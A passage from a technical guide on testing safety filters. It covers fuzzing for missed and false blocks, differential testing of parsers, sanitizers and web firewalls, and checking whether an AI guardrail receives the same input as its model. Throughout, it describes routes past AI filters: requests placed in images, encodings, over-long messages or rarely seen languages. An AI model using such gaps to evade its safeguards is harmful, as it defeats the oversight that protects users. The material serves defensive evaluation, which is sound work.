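The chat model results show why a fuzzing campaign needs varied seeds. The third model answered 5, 8 and 16 of the variants for three keywords, but 90 for the fourth. A tester who tried only one keyword could have concluded that the model was fairly safe or almost useless at refusing.

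### Searching for false blocks

A campaign that looks only for misses can't detect false blocks, and it may add to them. If the shop retrains its classifier on hundreds of missed requests that mention a sister's parcel, the classifier may start blocking customers who ask about gifts they bought for their sisters. The shop needs a second search that starts from permitted messages and looks for variants the filter wrongly blocks.

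Zhang and colleagues built ORFuzz to find harmless requests that chat models refuse. They first asked 20 volunteers to judge samples from existing test sets. The volunteers considered about half of the supposedly harmless prompts from one set, OR-Bench, to be harmful. A model that refuses those prompts may be right, so a high refusal rate on OR-Bench does not prove that the model is too cautious.

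ORFuzz sorts its seeds into eight safety categories and favours those that have already led to wrongful refusals. Some of its changes make a harmless request sound alarming, for example by replacing "end" with "kill" in a question about a computer process. A judge model trained on the volunteers' labels then estimates whether the request is harmless and whether the model refused it. The search gets the highest reward when both are true.

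Zhang and colleagues generated 450 prompts for each of five models. On average, the judge found that 7.0% were wrongly refused, or about 31 prompts per model, with a range from 1.3% for Phi-3.5 to 16.0% for Llama 3.1. The average was 1.9% for OR-Bench's method of rewriting harmful prompts, and 0.6% for an earlier fuzzer by Yu and colleagues that was redirected from harmful requests to this task. A tool that is good at finding misses may therefore be poor at finding false blocks.

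The judge makes mistakes, with an F1 score of 0.86 for recognising harmful prompts. A search that tries to maximise a judge's score tends to find prompts the judge gets wrong, so people should read the final results.

The team also published 1,855 of the most effective prompts as a test set, which ten models wrongly refused 63.6% of the time on average. That figure is a poor estimate of how often the models refuse ordinary requests, because a prompt was included only if at least three of the five original models wrongly refused it. This rule guarantees an average of at least 60% on those five, which were among the ten.

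Like most such tools, ORFuzz tests chat models, but the same search works on a filter, and a block is easier to recognise than a refusal. The shop can also judge more easily whether a block was correct, because the order database shows whether an order belongs to the customer asking about it, while people may disagree about whether a question is harmful.

### A campaign on the shop's filter

Suppose the shop picks 100 forbidden and 100 permitted seeds that its filter classifies correctly, and allows 15,000 queries for each group (all figures in this campaign are illustrative). In each group, it first runs 500 queries on every class of change. Thompson sampling then divides the remaining queries among the classes, with at least another 500 for each.

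| Class of change | Queries, forbidden seeds | Variants passed | Queries, permitted seeds | Variants blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Word | 2,000 | 60 | 4,500 | 270 |
| Sentence | 5,000 | 400 | 4,000 | 200 |
| Language | 3,500 | 210 | 2,500 | 75 |
| Format | 1,500 | 30 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Surrounding context | 2,000 | 190 | 2,000 | 40 |
| Total | 15,000 | 900 | 15,000 | 600 |

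Character changes rarely work because the normaliser undoes many of them. Changing individual words produces more false blocks than misses. One alarming word can raise the score of a harmless message, but a forbidden request usually contains several clues, so changing one word is less likely to hide it.

The filter takes 20 milliseconds per query, so running all 30,000 variants takes ten minutes. A language model writes the 15,000 sentence and language variants at €0.002 each, which costs €30. People then read the 1,500 apparent failures. This takes a little over eight hours at 20 seconds each and costs €250 at €30 an hour, about 90% of the total cost.

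The readers find that 270 of the 900 passed variants no longer ask for anything forbidden, and 90 of the 600 blocked variants now ask for something forbidden. That leaves 630 misses and 510 false blocks.

The shop has 1,140 failures, too many to repair one by one, so it looks for shared causes. Li and colleagues traced most of their failures to six recurring mistakes in how developers had written the rules. For each failure, the shop's tool undoes the changes one at a time and keeps each reversal if the verdict stays wrong. This leaves a small set of changes that are all needed to cause the failure. The shop then groups failures if their remaining changes are similar and the same part of the filter gave the wrong verdict.

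| What the failures have in common | Type | Failures | Seeds | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone mentions collecting a parcel for a friend or relative | Miss | 290 | 31 | The classifier learned mainly from blunt demands |
| The request follows a long complaint | Miss | 150 | 24 | The text exceeds the classifier's input limit |
| The request is in Polish | Miss | 140 | 18 | The training data contain few Polish examples |
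| The order number is in an older format | Miss | 25 | 6 | A pattern rule recognises only the current format |
| The customer asks about a gift she ordered | False block | 310 | 27 | The classifier reacts to relatives and addresses together |
| The customer asks how the shop protects other people's data | False block | 170 | 12 | The classifier reacts to the phrase "other customers" |
| No clear group | Both | 55 | 29 | Unknown |

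The causes in the last column are guesses until someone tests them. To check the second one, the shop can move the same request to the start of the message. If the filter then blocks it, the input limit is probably the cause. If not, the long complaint may be lowering the score in some other way.

The 25 misses with old order numbers could matter more than the 140 in Polish if many customers still have old receipts. To judge how important each group is, the shop can check how often that kind of message appears in its real traffic and what a wrong verdict would reveal.

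## Differential testing on parsers and sanitizers

People at the shop had to read all 1,500 apparent failures from the fuzzing campaign because they had no other way to identify the wrong verdicts. Parser testers can often avoid most of this work because a second parser usually exists for the same format. If the two parsers give different results for the same input, at least one is probably wrong, so testers need to read only the disagreements.

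*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how the computer maker DIGITAL tested compilers, which translate source code into instructions a computer can run, this way. A generator produced random C programs, several compilers translated each one, and a script compared what the translated programs printed. The team improved the generator in steps until most of its programs compiled and ran.

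When the results differed, another script repeatedly simplified the test program while preserving the disagreement. This typically reduced 500 or 600 lines to a few, and could take more than 10,000 compilations. The method exposed new compiler bugs every day that DIGITAL used it, though most were in the compilers the team had included for comparison.

### What a disagreement proves

The toy parser from the section on fuzzing turns a tag such as [60/3] into a price per item. Its specification allows prices with cents but doesn't mention spaces. Suppose another programmer writes a second parser from the same specification.

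| Input | First parser | Second parser | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [60/3] | 20 | 20 | They agree, and both are right |
| [70/4] | 17.5 | 17 | They disagree, because the second wrongly rounds down |
| [60/ 3] | "not two numbers" | 20 | They disagree, but the specification permits either answer |
| [1.50/3] | "not two numbers" | "not two numbers" | They agree, and both are wrong |

The disagreement over the space is a false alarm. McKeeman warns about such false alarms because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler writer, so two compilers can differ and both be correct. A disagreement proves that one side is wrong only if the specification allows a single answer.

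The price with cents shows the method's blind spot, which is that it can't detect an error both parsers share. For parsers that simply accept or reject an input, a short formula shows how much this can hide. If the parsers are wrong on shares *e*₁ and *e*₂ of the inputs, and both are wrong on a share *b*, then they disagree on

*d* = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*b*.

Suppose one parser is wrong on 5% of inputs and another on 4% (illustrative figures). If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.2% of inputs and they disagree on 8.6%, so comparing them reveals nearly every error. If both are wrong on 3%, they disagree on only 3%, although at least one is wrong on 6%. Parsers are likely to share errors like this when they use the same library, or when their programmers misread the same unclear passage in the specification. Frequent disagreement therefore proves that at least one parser is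 bad, but parsers that rarely disagree may both be bad.

### Certificates assembled from parts

When a browser connects to a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a digital document used to prove its identity. A certificate authority signs the certificate, and a higher authority may certify that authority in turn. The browser uses a TLS library, the software that sets up encrypted connections, to check the whole chain of certificates. If the library accepts a bad certificate, an attacker can impersonate a bank. Even so, the six libraries with published counts came with only 9 to 64 test certificates each.

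*Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (Brubaker, Jana and colleagues, 2014) built test certificates, called "frankencerts", from parts of 243,246 real ones collected by scanning the internet. For each frankencert, the generator took most fields from different originals chosen at random, then added as many as ten extensions, which are optional fields such as limits on what the certificate's owner may do with it. It also made each certificate name the one above it in the chain as its issuer, because otherwise every library would have stopped checking at that point. The results were correctly formatted but combined features in ways that no real certificate did.

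Brubaker and colleagues ran 8,127,600 frankencerts through eight libraries and grouped them by the combination of results from all eight. For example, if one library accepted a certificate and two others rejected it with particular error codes, that was one pattern. They found 208 patterns of disagreement and, after reading the source code, traced them to 15 root causes. A few were harmless differences that the standard permits, but many were serious security flaws.

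One of the flaws was in the GnuTLS library. Its programmers wanted it to accept certificates in the oldest format, version 1, only if the user's machine already trusted them. That format has no field to indicate whether a certificate's owner may issue certificates to others. The programmers switched off one setting that allowed version 1 certificates, but the code that accepted or rejected certificates checked a different one. The owner of an ordinary version 1 certificate could therefore issue convincing certificates for other people's websites. GnuTLS's own tests could not have caught this, because all its test certificates were version 3.

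Real certificates would not have exposed most of the problems either. Brubaker and colleagues list 16 ways in which the libraries disagreed, and the certificates in their original collection triggered only four of them.

Differential testing does not show which side is wrong. McKeeman suggests ranking compilers by how often they differ from the majority, leaving their developers to fix the bugs or prove the majority wrong. Testing with frankencerts found a case where the majority was wrong. A certificate authority can let a lower authority issue certificates but forbid it to create further authorities. Most libraries rejected chains under this restriction when the last certificate, the website's own, was also marked as an authority's, although the standard explicitly permits such chains. GnuTLS correctly accepted them, while MatrixSSL accepted them only because it ignored such restrictions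 altogether.

The choice of outputs to compare also matters. Brubaker and colleagues compared the reasons for rejecting certificates as well as the decisions to accept or reject them. Some certificates had expired and also came from an untrusted issuer. Rejecting them was correct, so comparing only the decisions would have shown nothing unusual. But Safari, and Chrome on Linux, showed only an expiry warning, which many people click through, and didn't mention the untrusted issuer, a far more dangerous problem.

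### Why filters suffer most

With a filter, two programs parse every input, whereas a TLS connection normally depends on only one of the libraries being compared. The filter decides whether the input is safe, then the other program acts on it. An attacker only needs an input that the filter parses as harmless and the other program parses as an attack.

This can happen even if neither program has a bug. A web address may contain the same parameter twice with different values. The Go language's standard web library returns the first value, while Django, a framework for building websites in Python, returns the last, and both document this behavior. A filter written in Go in front of a Django site could therefore check a value that the site never uses. The shop would have the same problem if its filter checked the first order number in a message and its order tool looked up the last. Such a disagreement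 can be a security hole in a filter, even though it would be a false alarm in a compiler test.

The Django example comes from *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, in which Ali and Smith examined 18 known cases of parser disagreement and found eight root causes. The table gives one case for each cause.

| Root cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Programming mistake | Android's signature checker misread a length as a negative number, so it checked different bytes from the ones Android installed |
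| Unclear end of a field | Internet Explorer displayed the start of a web address, which named a trusted site, but loaded a different site named later in the address |
| One format inside another | Zoom's server and app disagreed about where a malformed character ended, so the app found two messages where the server had found one |
| Different normalisation | Two servers in an F5 network product simplified the same address differently, so a request could reach a forbidden file |
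| An instruction that one program ignores | A proxy (a server that forwards requests) at GitLab ignored a header that told the server behind it to treat the request as another type |
| Duplicate entries | Android checked the signature of one file in an app and installed another file with the same name |
| A person misreads the screen | Attackers gave a file a name that looked like part of the PDF reader's own safety message |
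| Unclear specification | Email programs disagree about whether the part of an address after the @ may contain an underscore |

Ali and Smith chose these cases to illustrate the causes, so the survey doesn't show how common each cause is. It does show that a popular test for disagreements is too narrow. That test gives both parsers a valid input and compares their parse trees, the structures they build from the text. In several cases, the input was invalid and both programs should have rejected it. In the GitLab case, the programs could have built identical trees and still behaved differently, because only one acted on the header. A tester therefore also needs invalid inputs and a record of what each program does with them.

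### HTML sanitizers and browsers

After cleaning something like a forum comment, a sanitizer writes out the remaining HTML as text for the reader's browser to parse. If the sanitizer wrongly parses code as ordinary text, it may leave the code in place, and the browser may then run it.

HTML makes such mistakes likely. Browsers almost always repair a faulty page rather than reject it, sometimes by moving elements, and they apply different parsing rules inside drawings and mathematical formulas. A sanitizer would have to imitate all of this to predict what the browser will do.

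Klein and Johns (2024), in *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time*, measured how often HTML sanitizers fail. They picked 47 tags with awkward parsing rules from the HTML specification. Their generator, MutaGen, built each fragment around one of three simple pieces of code that any sanitizer should remove, adding up to 25 random elements such as an opening tag or a badly closed comment. It produced 12 million different fragments.

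Klein and Johns ran the fragments through 11 sanitizers written in five programming languages, using each sanitizer's default settings and, where possible, relaxed settings that allowed every tag in the test. They then opened the results in three browsers. The code in every fragment did nothing except report that it had run, so any report from sanitized text meant that the sanitizer had failed. This is a much better oracle than a disagreement between two parsers, because nobody has to decide which parser is right.

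Nine of the 11 sanitizers let some code through, six of them with default settings. Klein and Johns also measured how closely each sanitizer's parse tree matched the browser's. They listed the path to every endpoint in both trees and calculated

similarity = *c* / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ − *c*),

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of paths in the two trees and *c* is the number they share. Identical trees score 1. The table shows six of the sanitizers.

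| Sanitizer | Similarity to Chrome | Fragments that ran, default settings | Fragments that ran, relaxed settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| rgrove/sanitize | 0.94 | 0 | 2,178 |
| HtmlSanitizer | 0.90 | 0 | 966 |
| Typo3 | 0.52 | 4,754 | 52,214 |
| sanitize-html | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| loofah | 0.22 | 0 | Not available |
| HtmlRuleSanitizer | 0.15 | 5,080 | 34,384 |

Accurate parsing did not guarantee safety. The sanitizer whose parsing was closest to Chrome's failed under relaxed settings, while sanitize-html and loofah, the only two that no attack bypassed, parsed the fragments quite differently from Chrome. They seem to have been protected by encoding all remaining text so that a browser can only display it. Klein and Johns list 16 separate bypasses in the sanitizers that were still maintained, and consistent encoding would have prevented 14 of them. Inaccurate parsing still makes a sanitizer delete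 or rearrange harmless formatting.

Some sanitizers made harmless input dangerous. Of the 12 million fragments, 19,843 ran code only after a sanitizer had processed them. In one case, a sanitizer correctly parsed encoded code as text, but then output it without the encoding.

MutaGen's fragments are deliberately hard to parse, so the similarity scores for ordinary comments would probably be higher. The relaxed settings were also more permissive than most websites need, although most of the bypasses required only one or two extra allowed tags. The flaws still matter in practice. In a talk also called *Parse Me Baby One More Time*, Klein describes a similar flaw in HotCRP, a website that several leading security conferences use to manage submissions. An attacker could have used it to steal the passwords of people who visited a fake conference page.

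Comparing the sanitizers only with one another would have been less reliable. SonarSource, a company that sells security tools, reports in its blog post *Sanitize Client-Side* that a single flaw affected most sanitizers written in PHP. A test that compared those sanitizers could have missed the flaw because they all gave the same output.

Klein and Johns conclude that a sanitizer running on a web server cannot be both accurate and secure. The server can't be sure which browser will display the text or where in the page it will go, and browsers differ from one another. When a page inserted the fragments into itself, Chromium ran code from about 669,000 of them and Firefox from about 498,000.

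Klein and Johns argue that sanitizing should happen in the browser, using the same parser that will display the result. Browsers also update themselves, whereas many websites are slow to install new versions of their sanitizers. They point to the Sanitizer API, a built-in browser sanitizer that was still a proposal when they wrote. For websites that sanitize on the server, they recommend a second defence, a strict policy that lets the browser run only scripts the site has marked as its own.

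### Firewalls and web frameworks

A web application firewall can't run in the user's browser, because the user may be the attacker, so it may still read a request differently from the website behind it. In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) searched for such differences in five widely used firewalls.

They started with simple attacks that every firewall blocked when the request had an ordinary format. A fuzzer then changed only the format around the attack, so if a changed request got through, the format was the reason. The fuzzer used grammars for three formats that browsers and apps use to send data: multipart (mostly for forms with file uploads), JSON and XML.

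In a multipart request, for example, a header declares the text that marks where each field starts and ends. An old standard allows the sender to declare this marker in several pieces. Some firewalls used the wrong marker and found only a harmless field, while the framework behind them assembled the pieces and read the field containing the attack.

Akhavani and colleagues counted a bypass only if the firewall passed the request and the web framework behind it recovered the attack intact. The second condition matters because most firewalls let through requests they can't parse. Without it, more than half of the changed requests might have counted as bypasses, although many were too badly damaged for any website to use. *The HTTP Garden* (2024), which fuzzes web servers, also examines both the server in front and the one behind it, because the front server's output doesn't reveal every parsing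 fault.

The fuzzer sent 373,670 requests. Akhavani and colleagues then discarded any bypass that included an unnecessary change, which left 1,207 bypasses. The paper gives the number of frameworks as six in one place but lists seven in another, apparently because it sometimes leaves out the basic web server in Node.js.

| Format | Bypasses | Types of change |
|---|---|---|
| Multipart | 351 | 12 |
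| JSON | 557 | 5 |
| XML | 299 | 7 |
| Total | 1,207 | 24 |

The number of underlying faults is probably much closer to 24 than to 1,207, because the larger figure counts the same change again for each pair of firewall and framework. It can also count different invalid characters inserted in the same place as separate bypasses.

These bypasses seem to have affected four of the five firewalls: Cloudflare, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud Armor and ModSecurity. Their makers all acknowledged the problem. The paper's summary also counts AWS as affected, but its table of results lists no bypasses for AWS, and a later passage mentions "the lack of successful bypasses against AWS WAF".

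A website that never uses multipart can still be open to the multipart bypasses if it accepts the format. To see how many sites do, Akhavani and colleagues took password-reset forms from 100 popular websites and resent the requests as multipart. More than 90% of the sites accepted them, so an attacker can often choose whichever format the firewall handles worst. That percentage is based on only about 50 sites, because the team excluded the rest for reasons such as language.

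### A proxy that rewrites requests

Akhavani and colleagues also built a fix, a proxy called HTTP-Normalizer that sits in front of the firewall. It parses each multipart request strictly by the standard and rejects it if it is malformed or relies on outdated features. Otherwise, it builds a new request from only the necessary parts. The firewall and the framework both receive this new request, which leaves much less room for them to parse it differently.

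The team tested the proxy on 63 of the multipart bypasses, chosen to include all 12 types. The proxy rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, and Cloudflare's firewall then blocked all eight. It also accepted every valid request in a set taken from the tests of three other programs.

The proxy doesn't handle JSON or XML, which account for 856 of the 1,207 bypasses, although the paper's summary says it stops every bypass in the study. The team did not test the proxy on real traffic, where strict rules might block customers with old software, and they did not fuzz it. They argue that the firewall would block any attack that got past the proxy, except for the bypasses they had already found. That assumes the first round of fuzzing found every bypass. It also overlooks that the proxy writes new requests, which the firewall may never have received in testing.

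Like an HTML sanitizer, the proxy parses its input and writes it out for another program to parse, so the same kind of error is possible. Its job is easier, though, because it can discard everything except a small part of the format that most programs read the same way, while a sanitizer has to preserve the user's formatting. In both cases, the second program has to work from the cleaned copy, whereas the shop's filter checks a normalised message and the model receives the original.

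## Comparing a guardrail with the model behind it and with other guardrails

The normaliser is one of several things that can give the shop's filter and its model different inputs. A long complaint may exceed the filter's length limit but fit within the model's, and a customer may upload a photo that only the model can read. Before judging the filter's verdicts, the shop should therefore check that the filter receives the same input as the model. It can then run other filters on the same messages and have people label any messages on which the filters disagree.

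### Recording what each one receives

The first check needs a log of the text that reaches the classifier after the filter has normalised it and cut it to length, and a log of everything that reaches the model, including files, tool results and earlier messages. The shop sends a harmless message containing a made-up word, then searches both logs for that word.

| Where the inputs can differ | Harmless test | What to compare |
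|---|---|---|
| Character normalisation | A marker with an accented letter | The version of the letter in each log |
| Tokenisation | A marker in each script the shop's customers use | The text after turning each program's tokens back into characters |
| Length limit | A long message with a numbered marker every 100 words | The last number in each log |
| Decoding | A marker in a machine encoding | Whether the filter's log has the plain marker, and whether the model can repeat it |
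| Files and images | A PDF with one marker in its text and another in a picture | Which markers the filter's log contains and which the model can repeat |
| Conversation history | A marker in the first message and a question about it in the third | Whether the filter's third log entry contains the marker |

For encoded text and images, the shop has to query the model as well as read the logs. Both logs may contain the same encoded string even when the model can decode it and the classifier can't.

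A forbidden request could be in the part that the filter never receives, as with the web firewalls in WAFFLED. Content that reaches only the filter could cause false blocks.

Suppliers document some of these gaps. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, its filter service checks each message without the earlier conversation. Model Armor doesn't decode machine encodings, and it skips audio, video and images inside files. With its two standard methods, it also skips an image that arrives together with text, so the shop would have to submit a customer's photo separately from her question. OpenAI's moderation model accepts images but checks them for only some of its categories, according to *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*.

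Length limits vary widely. Meta's Prompt Guard reads at most 512 tokens, and Meta recommends splitting longer text into segments. The segments should overlap, because a request cut in two may look harmless in both halves. Google Cloud gives a limit of 65,536 tokens for its injection filter, which returns "skipped" rather than "no match" if it finds nothing in a longer text. A program that blocks only on a match would let that text through even though the filter had not checked all of it. Another version of Google's documentation gives a limit of 2,000 tokens, so the shop can't rely on a limit it looked up once. That version also warns that longer text lowers accuracy without causing an error.

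Some filters report how much they checked. AWS's *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* describes two counts, the characters the filter checked and the total characters, and *GuardrailImageCoverage* describes the same two counts for images. The shop could raise an alert whenever the two counts differ, but the alert would miss any file that the shop's own program never sent to the filter.

If a supplier gives no access to the filter's input, the shop can add the marker to the filter's list of blocked words. A block then shows that the word-list check reached the marker, but not that the classifier did, because the two may have different limits.

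### Who produced the refusal

An assistant can refuse nearly every harmful request even if its filter receives none of them, because the model also refuses. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (August 2026) separated filter blocks from model refusals in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. When their filter blocked a request, the program returned a fixed sentence and never called the model, so no reply could be both a block and a model refusal.

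They counted a reply as a block only if it matched the fixed sentence exactly. A looser search for similar wording would also have counted some of the model's own refusals. A judge model then identified refusals among the remaining replies, which gave

filter's share = blocks / (blocks + model's refusals).

The calculation needs only stored replies, so evaluators can apply it to tests they have already run.

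Zhang and colleagues put WildGuard, which reads only text, in front of two open models that accept text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each test used 100 harmful requests. In one setting the request was in an image, and in the other two it was text disguised by one of two published encoding methods.

| What the filter received | Filter's blocks | Model's refusals | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
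| A fixed placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | 91 (InternVL3), 36 (Pixtral) | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the model received it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Only the filter's input changed. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests with disguised requests, the filter again blocked 28 to 30 requests in disguised form and 98 in plain form.

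Whether the filter produced less than half of the refusals in the middle row depends partly on what counts as a refusal. With one of the encodings, InternVL3 refused 34 requests, but the judge also found harmful content in 13 of those replies. Excluding such partial refusals raises the filter's share to 57% for that encoding on both models, and to 43–45% for the other.

The share also doesn't measure how much harm the filter prevented. In the same InternVL3 test, the filter blocked 28 requests but reduced harmful replies only from 57 to 48. The model would probably have refused many of the blocked requests anyway, or failed to answer them usefully. To find out what its filter adds, the shop needs to run the same messages with the filter off.

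### Filters that receive no image

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues sent plainly worded harmful requests, each once as text and once as a picture of the same words. They sent each picture with a fixed text instruction to answer the question in the image. They then did the same with harmless requests. The table shows how many of each 100 requests the filters blocked.

| Filter | Harmful, as text | Harmful, as image | Ordinary harmless, as text | Ordinary harmless, as image |
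|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 99 | 99 | 14 | 11 |

The two text-only filters also passed the images of another 100 harmless requests, chosen because they resemble harmful ones, so they gave the same verdict on all 300 images. Since the verdict never changed with the content, the harmless images rule out the explanation that the filters were bad at recognising harm in pictures. Someone might have drawn that conclusion if Zhang and colleagues had tested only harmful images. The program discarded the image before calling either filter, so retraining the filters on more examples would not have helped.

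With GuardReasoner-VL, which reads images as well as text, all 100 replies to the harmful images sent to InternVL3 were refusals, and the filter produced 99 of them. With either text-only filter, WildGuard or Llama Guard 3, 91 of the 100 replies were refusals. The totals were close because InternVL3 itself produced all 91 of those refusals. The choice of filter mattered much more with Pixtral, which gave harmful answers to 60% of the image requests without a filter, 59% with WildGuard, 61% with Llama Guard 3 and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL.

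But GuardReasoner-VL also blocked 81 of the 100 images of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. It was about as strict with the same requests in text, blocking 76.

### Giving the filter the decoded request

The 99% share comes from an evaluation error. A benchmark of disguised requests may store the plain request beside the disguised one, and a test program can easily pass the plain one to the filter by mistake. In real use the filter receives only the disguised request, and recovering the plain one is the difficult part of the task.

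WildGuard appeared to cut harmful replies by 38 to 59 percentage points when tested on the plain request, but by only 9 to 20 points when tested on the request as sent. The smallest of the four reductions on the request as sent was not statistically significant. Mistakenly testing on the plain request made the filter look 2.5 to 6 times as useful as it was.

Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with ECSO, a defence in which the model checks its own answer and, if the answer looks harmful, writes a new one from a description of the image. The test had used a plain harmful request in place of the attack's disguised one. When they corrected the input, ECSO's largest apparent benefit fell from 63 points to 3. They had expected the plain request to help the model recognise its harmful answers, but when they changed one step at a time, it made no significant difference to that check. Most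 of the effect came from the last step, where the plain request replaced the disguised one in the prompt for the new answer.

The original ECSO code uses one field for the request at every step, so it can't separate what the attacker sent from what the benchmark recorded. Zhang and colleagues also examined four other test programs and a widely used benchmark. They found code and data that would make it easy to confuse the two, but no other published result inflated by this mistake.

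The shop could make this mistake too, because it stores each encoded variant with the seed it came from. If its test script sent the filter the seed instead of the variant, the filter would seem to handle encoded messages well. The shop can catch the error by comparing the filter's log with the message the customer would have sent.

### How often filters disagree

Once the shop knows that its filter receives the right input, it can compare the filter's verdicts with those of other filters. This is called differential testing, and it doesn't require labeled messages. Published audits suggest that the filters will disagree on many messages.

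For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. The table shows the services' error rates on two of the four datasets, each half hateful and half not. Civil Comments contains mostly open hostility, while SBIC focuses on stereotypes and implied insults.

| Service | False blocks, Civil Comments | Misses, Civil Comments | False blocks, SBIC | Misses, SBIC |
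|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Services with such different error rates must disagree on many inputs, though the services may have changed since 2024. All five also missed a larger share of implied hate than of explicit hate.

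Filters that agree on most messages can still disagree often on rare ones, just as a judge and human labels can. In the 2026 paper *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, Llama Guard and a judge based on DeepSeek agreed on 361 of 400 model replies (90%), but the judge passed 26 of the 62 replies that Llama Guard had flagged.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected from chance:

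κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement two filters would reach if they flagged the same numbers of replies at random. Here *p*ₑ is 0.76, because both systems pass most replies, so κ is only 0.59. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports similar values for three automated judges, with 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard and 0.47 and 0.48 for the other two pairs.

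### Sorting the disagreements

Two filters may disagree because their policies differ, their thresholds differ or one of them has a fault. The shop can check for threshold differences automatically by setting both filters to block the same share of its ordinary messages, say 1%, and running them again. If a disagreement disappears, the threshold probably caused it. One of the original verdicts may still be wrong under the shop's policy, in which case the remedy is to reconsider the threshold.

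Suppliers can set very different thresholds. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran seven systems on 1.3 million generated sentences and inferred that Mistral's moderation service flags anything that scores above 0.629, while OpenAI's starts flagging at about 0.40. A poor threshold can also make a filter look worse than it is. On ToxiGen, another dataset that Hartmann and colleagues used, Perspective missed 75.4% of hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless ones. But it scored a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one about 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts.

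Policy differences remain after the thresholds are matched. In Fasching and Lelkes's tests, Mistral's service scored positive sentences about white nationalists above 0.99 for hate, while OpenAI's scored them at 0.02. Mistral's service seems to react to the group being mentioned, while OpenAI's seems to react to what the sentence says about the group. Neither is necessarily a fault, since a platform may want to block praise for white nationalists. A reviewer can identify such cases by comparing the message with each supplier's list of forbidden categories. These lists change even within one product family. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that Llama Guard went from six categories to 13.

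The shop might try to remove policy differences by giving the same written policy to filters that accept one. This may not work fully, because such filters don't always follow the text. *LPG* (2026) describes a test that deleted the rule an unsafe message had broken, so that the right verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a filter built to apply custom policies, changed its verdict to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned before answering.

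The remaining disagreements are possible faults. Some come from the program that reads the verdicts. *ThinkGuard* (2025) shows Llama Guard 2 producing conflicting labels for the same text, and a program could record either one. Others may come from the filters receiving different input, which can be checked in the logs. A person should judge the rest by applying the shop's policy to each message without knowing what either filter decided.

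### Filters that make the same mistakes

As with parsers, a comparison can't reveal a mistake that both filters make. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for how often two filters miss the same message. If two filters miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the forbidden messages, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

*b* = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

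Suppose two filters each miss 20% of forbidden messages (an illustrative figure). If their misses are independent, 4% of those messages get past both filters, and the filters disagree on 32%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% get past both, and the filters disagree on only 16%.

Many filters may make the same mistakes because they share training data or are built on other filters. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) compares several filters trained on the same few public datasets, including WildGuardMix. According to *Trust The Typical* (2026), GPT-4 labelled WildGuardMix's training examples, so any filter trained on them may learn GPT-4's errors. *ThinkGuard* reports that Aegis Guard behaves much like Llama Guard, the filter it is built on.

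*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small filter trained to reproduce a larger one's verdicts. The developers did not use the larger filter to label the test set, because comparing the small filter with those labels would have measured agreement between the two filters rather than accuracy.

Buying filters from different companies may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same underlying architecture, made more similar errors. But more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judge models from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. These studies used different tasks, so it's still unclear how much changing suppliers would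 help with filters.

Adding filters has limited benefit if they make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judge models contained about as much information as two independent ones, and that adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference. The shop would probably gain more from a different kind of check, such as a rule that looks up who placed the order. The shop can estimate how correlated the filters' errors are for its own policy by running both filters on its 1,100 labelled messages and counting how often both are wrong.

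Agreement to pass a message is especially suspect, because Kang and colleagues found that filters had much higher precision than recall across the domains they tested. This means that most of the filters' mistakes were passing something forbidden.

### Choosing what to label

Suppose the shop runs 10,000 unlabelled customer messages through its own filter and a bought filter for personal data (the figures are illustrative). The shop can keep the bought filter in a logging mode, such as Model Armor's "Inspect only", so customers don't notice the test. The filters agree on 9,600 messages and disagree on 400.

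People read all 400 cases and attribute 180 to policy differences. Most of these occur because the bought filter blocks any request for an address, including a customer's question about a gift she ordered. Another 110 are threshold differences, 50 are faults in the bought filter, and the remaining 60 are confirmed faults in the shop's own filter.

Suppose the shop's filter has 100 such faults among the 10,000 messages, and the bought filter made the same mistake on 40 of them. A random sample of 400 messages would contain about four of the 100 faults.

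| | 400 disagreements | 400 random messages |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 60 | About 4 |
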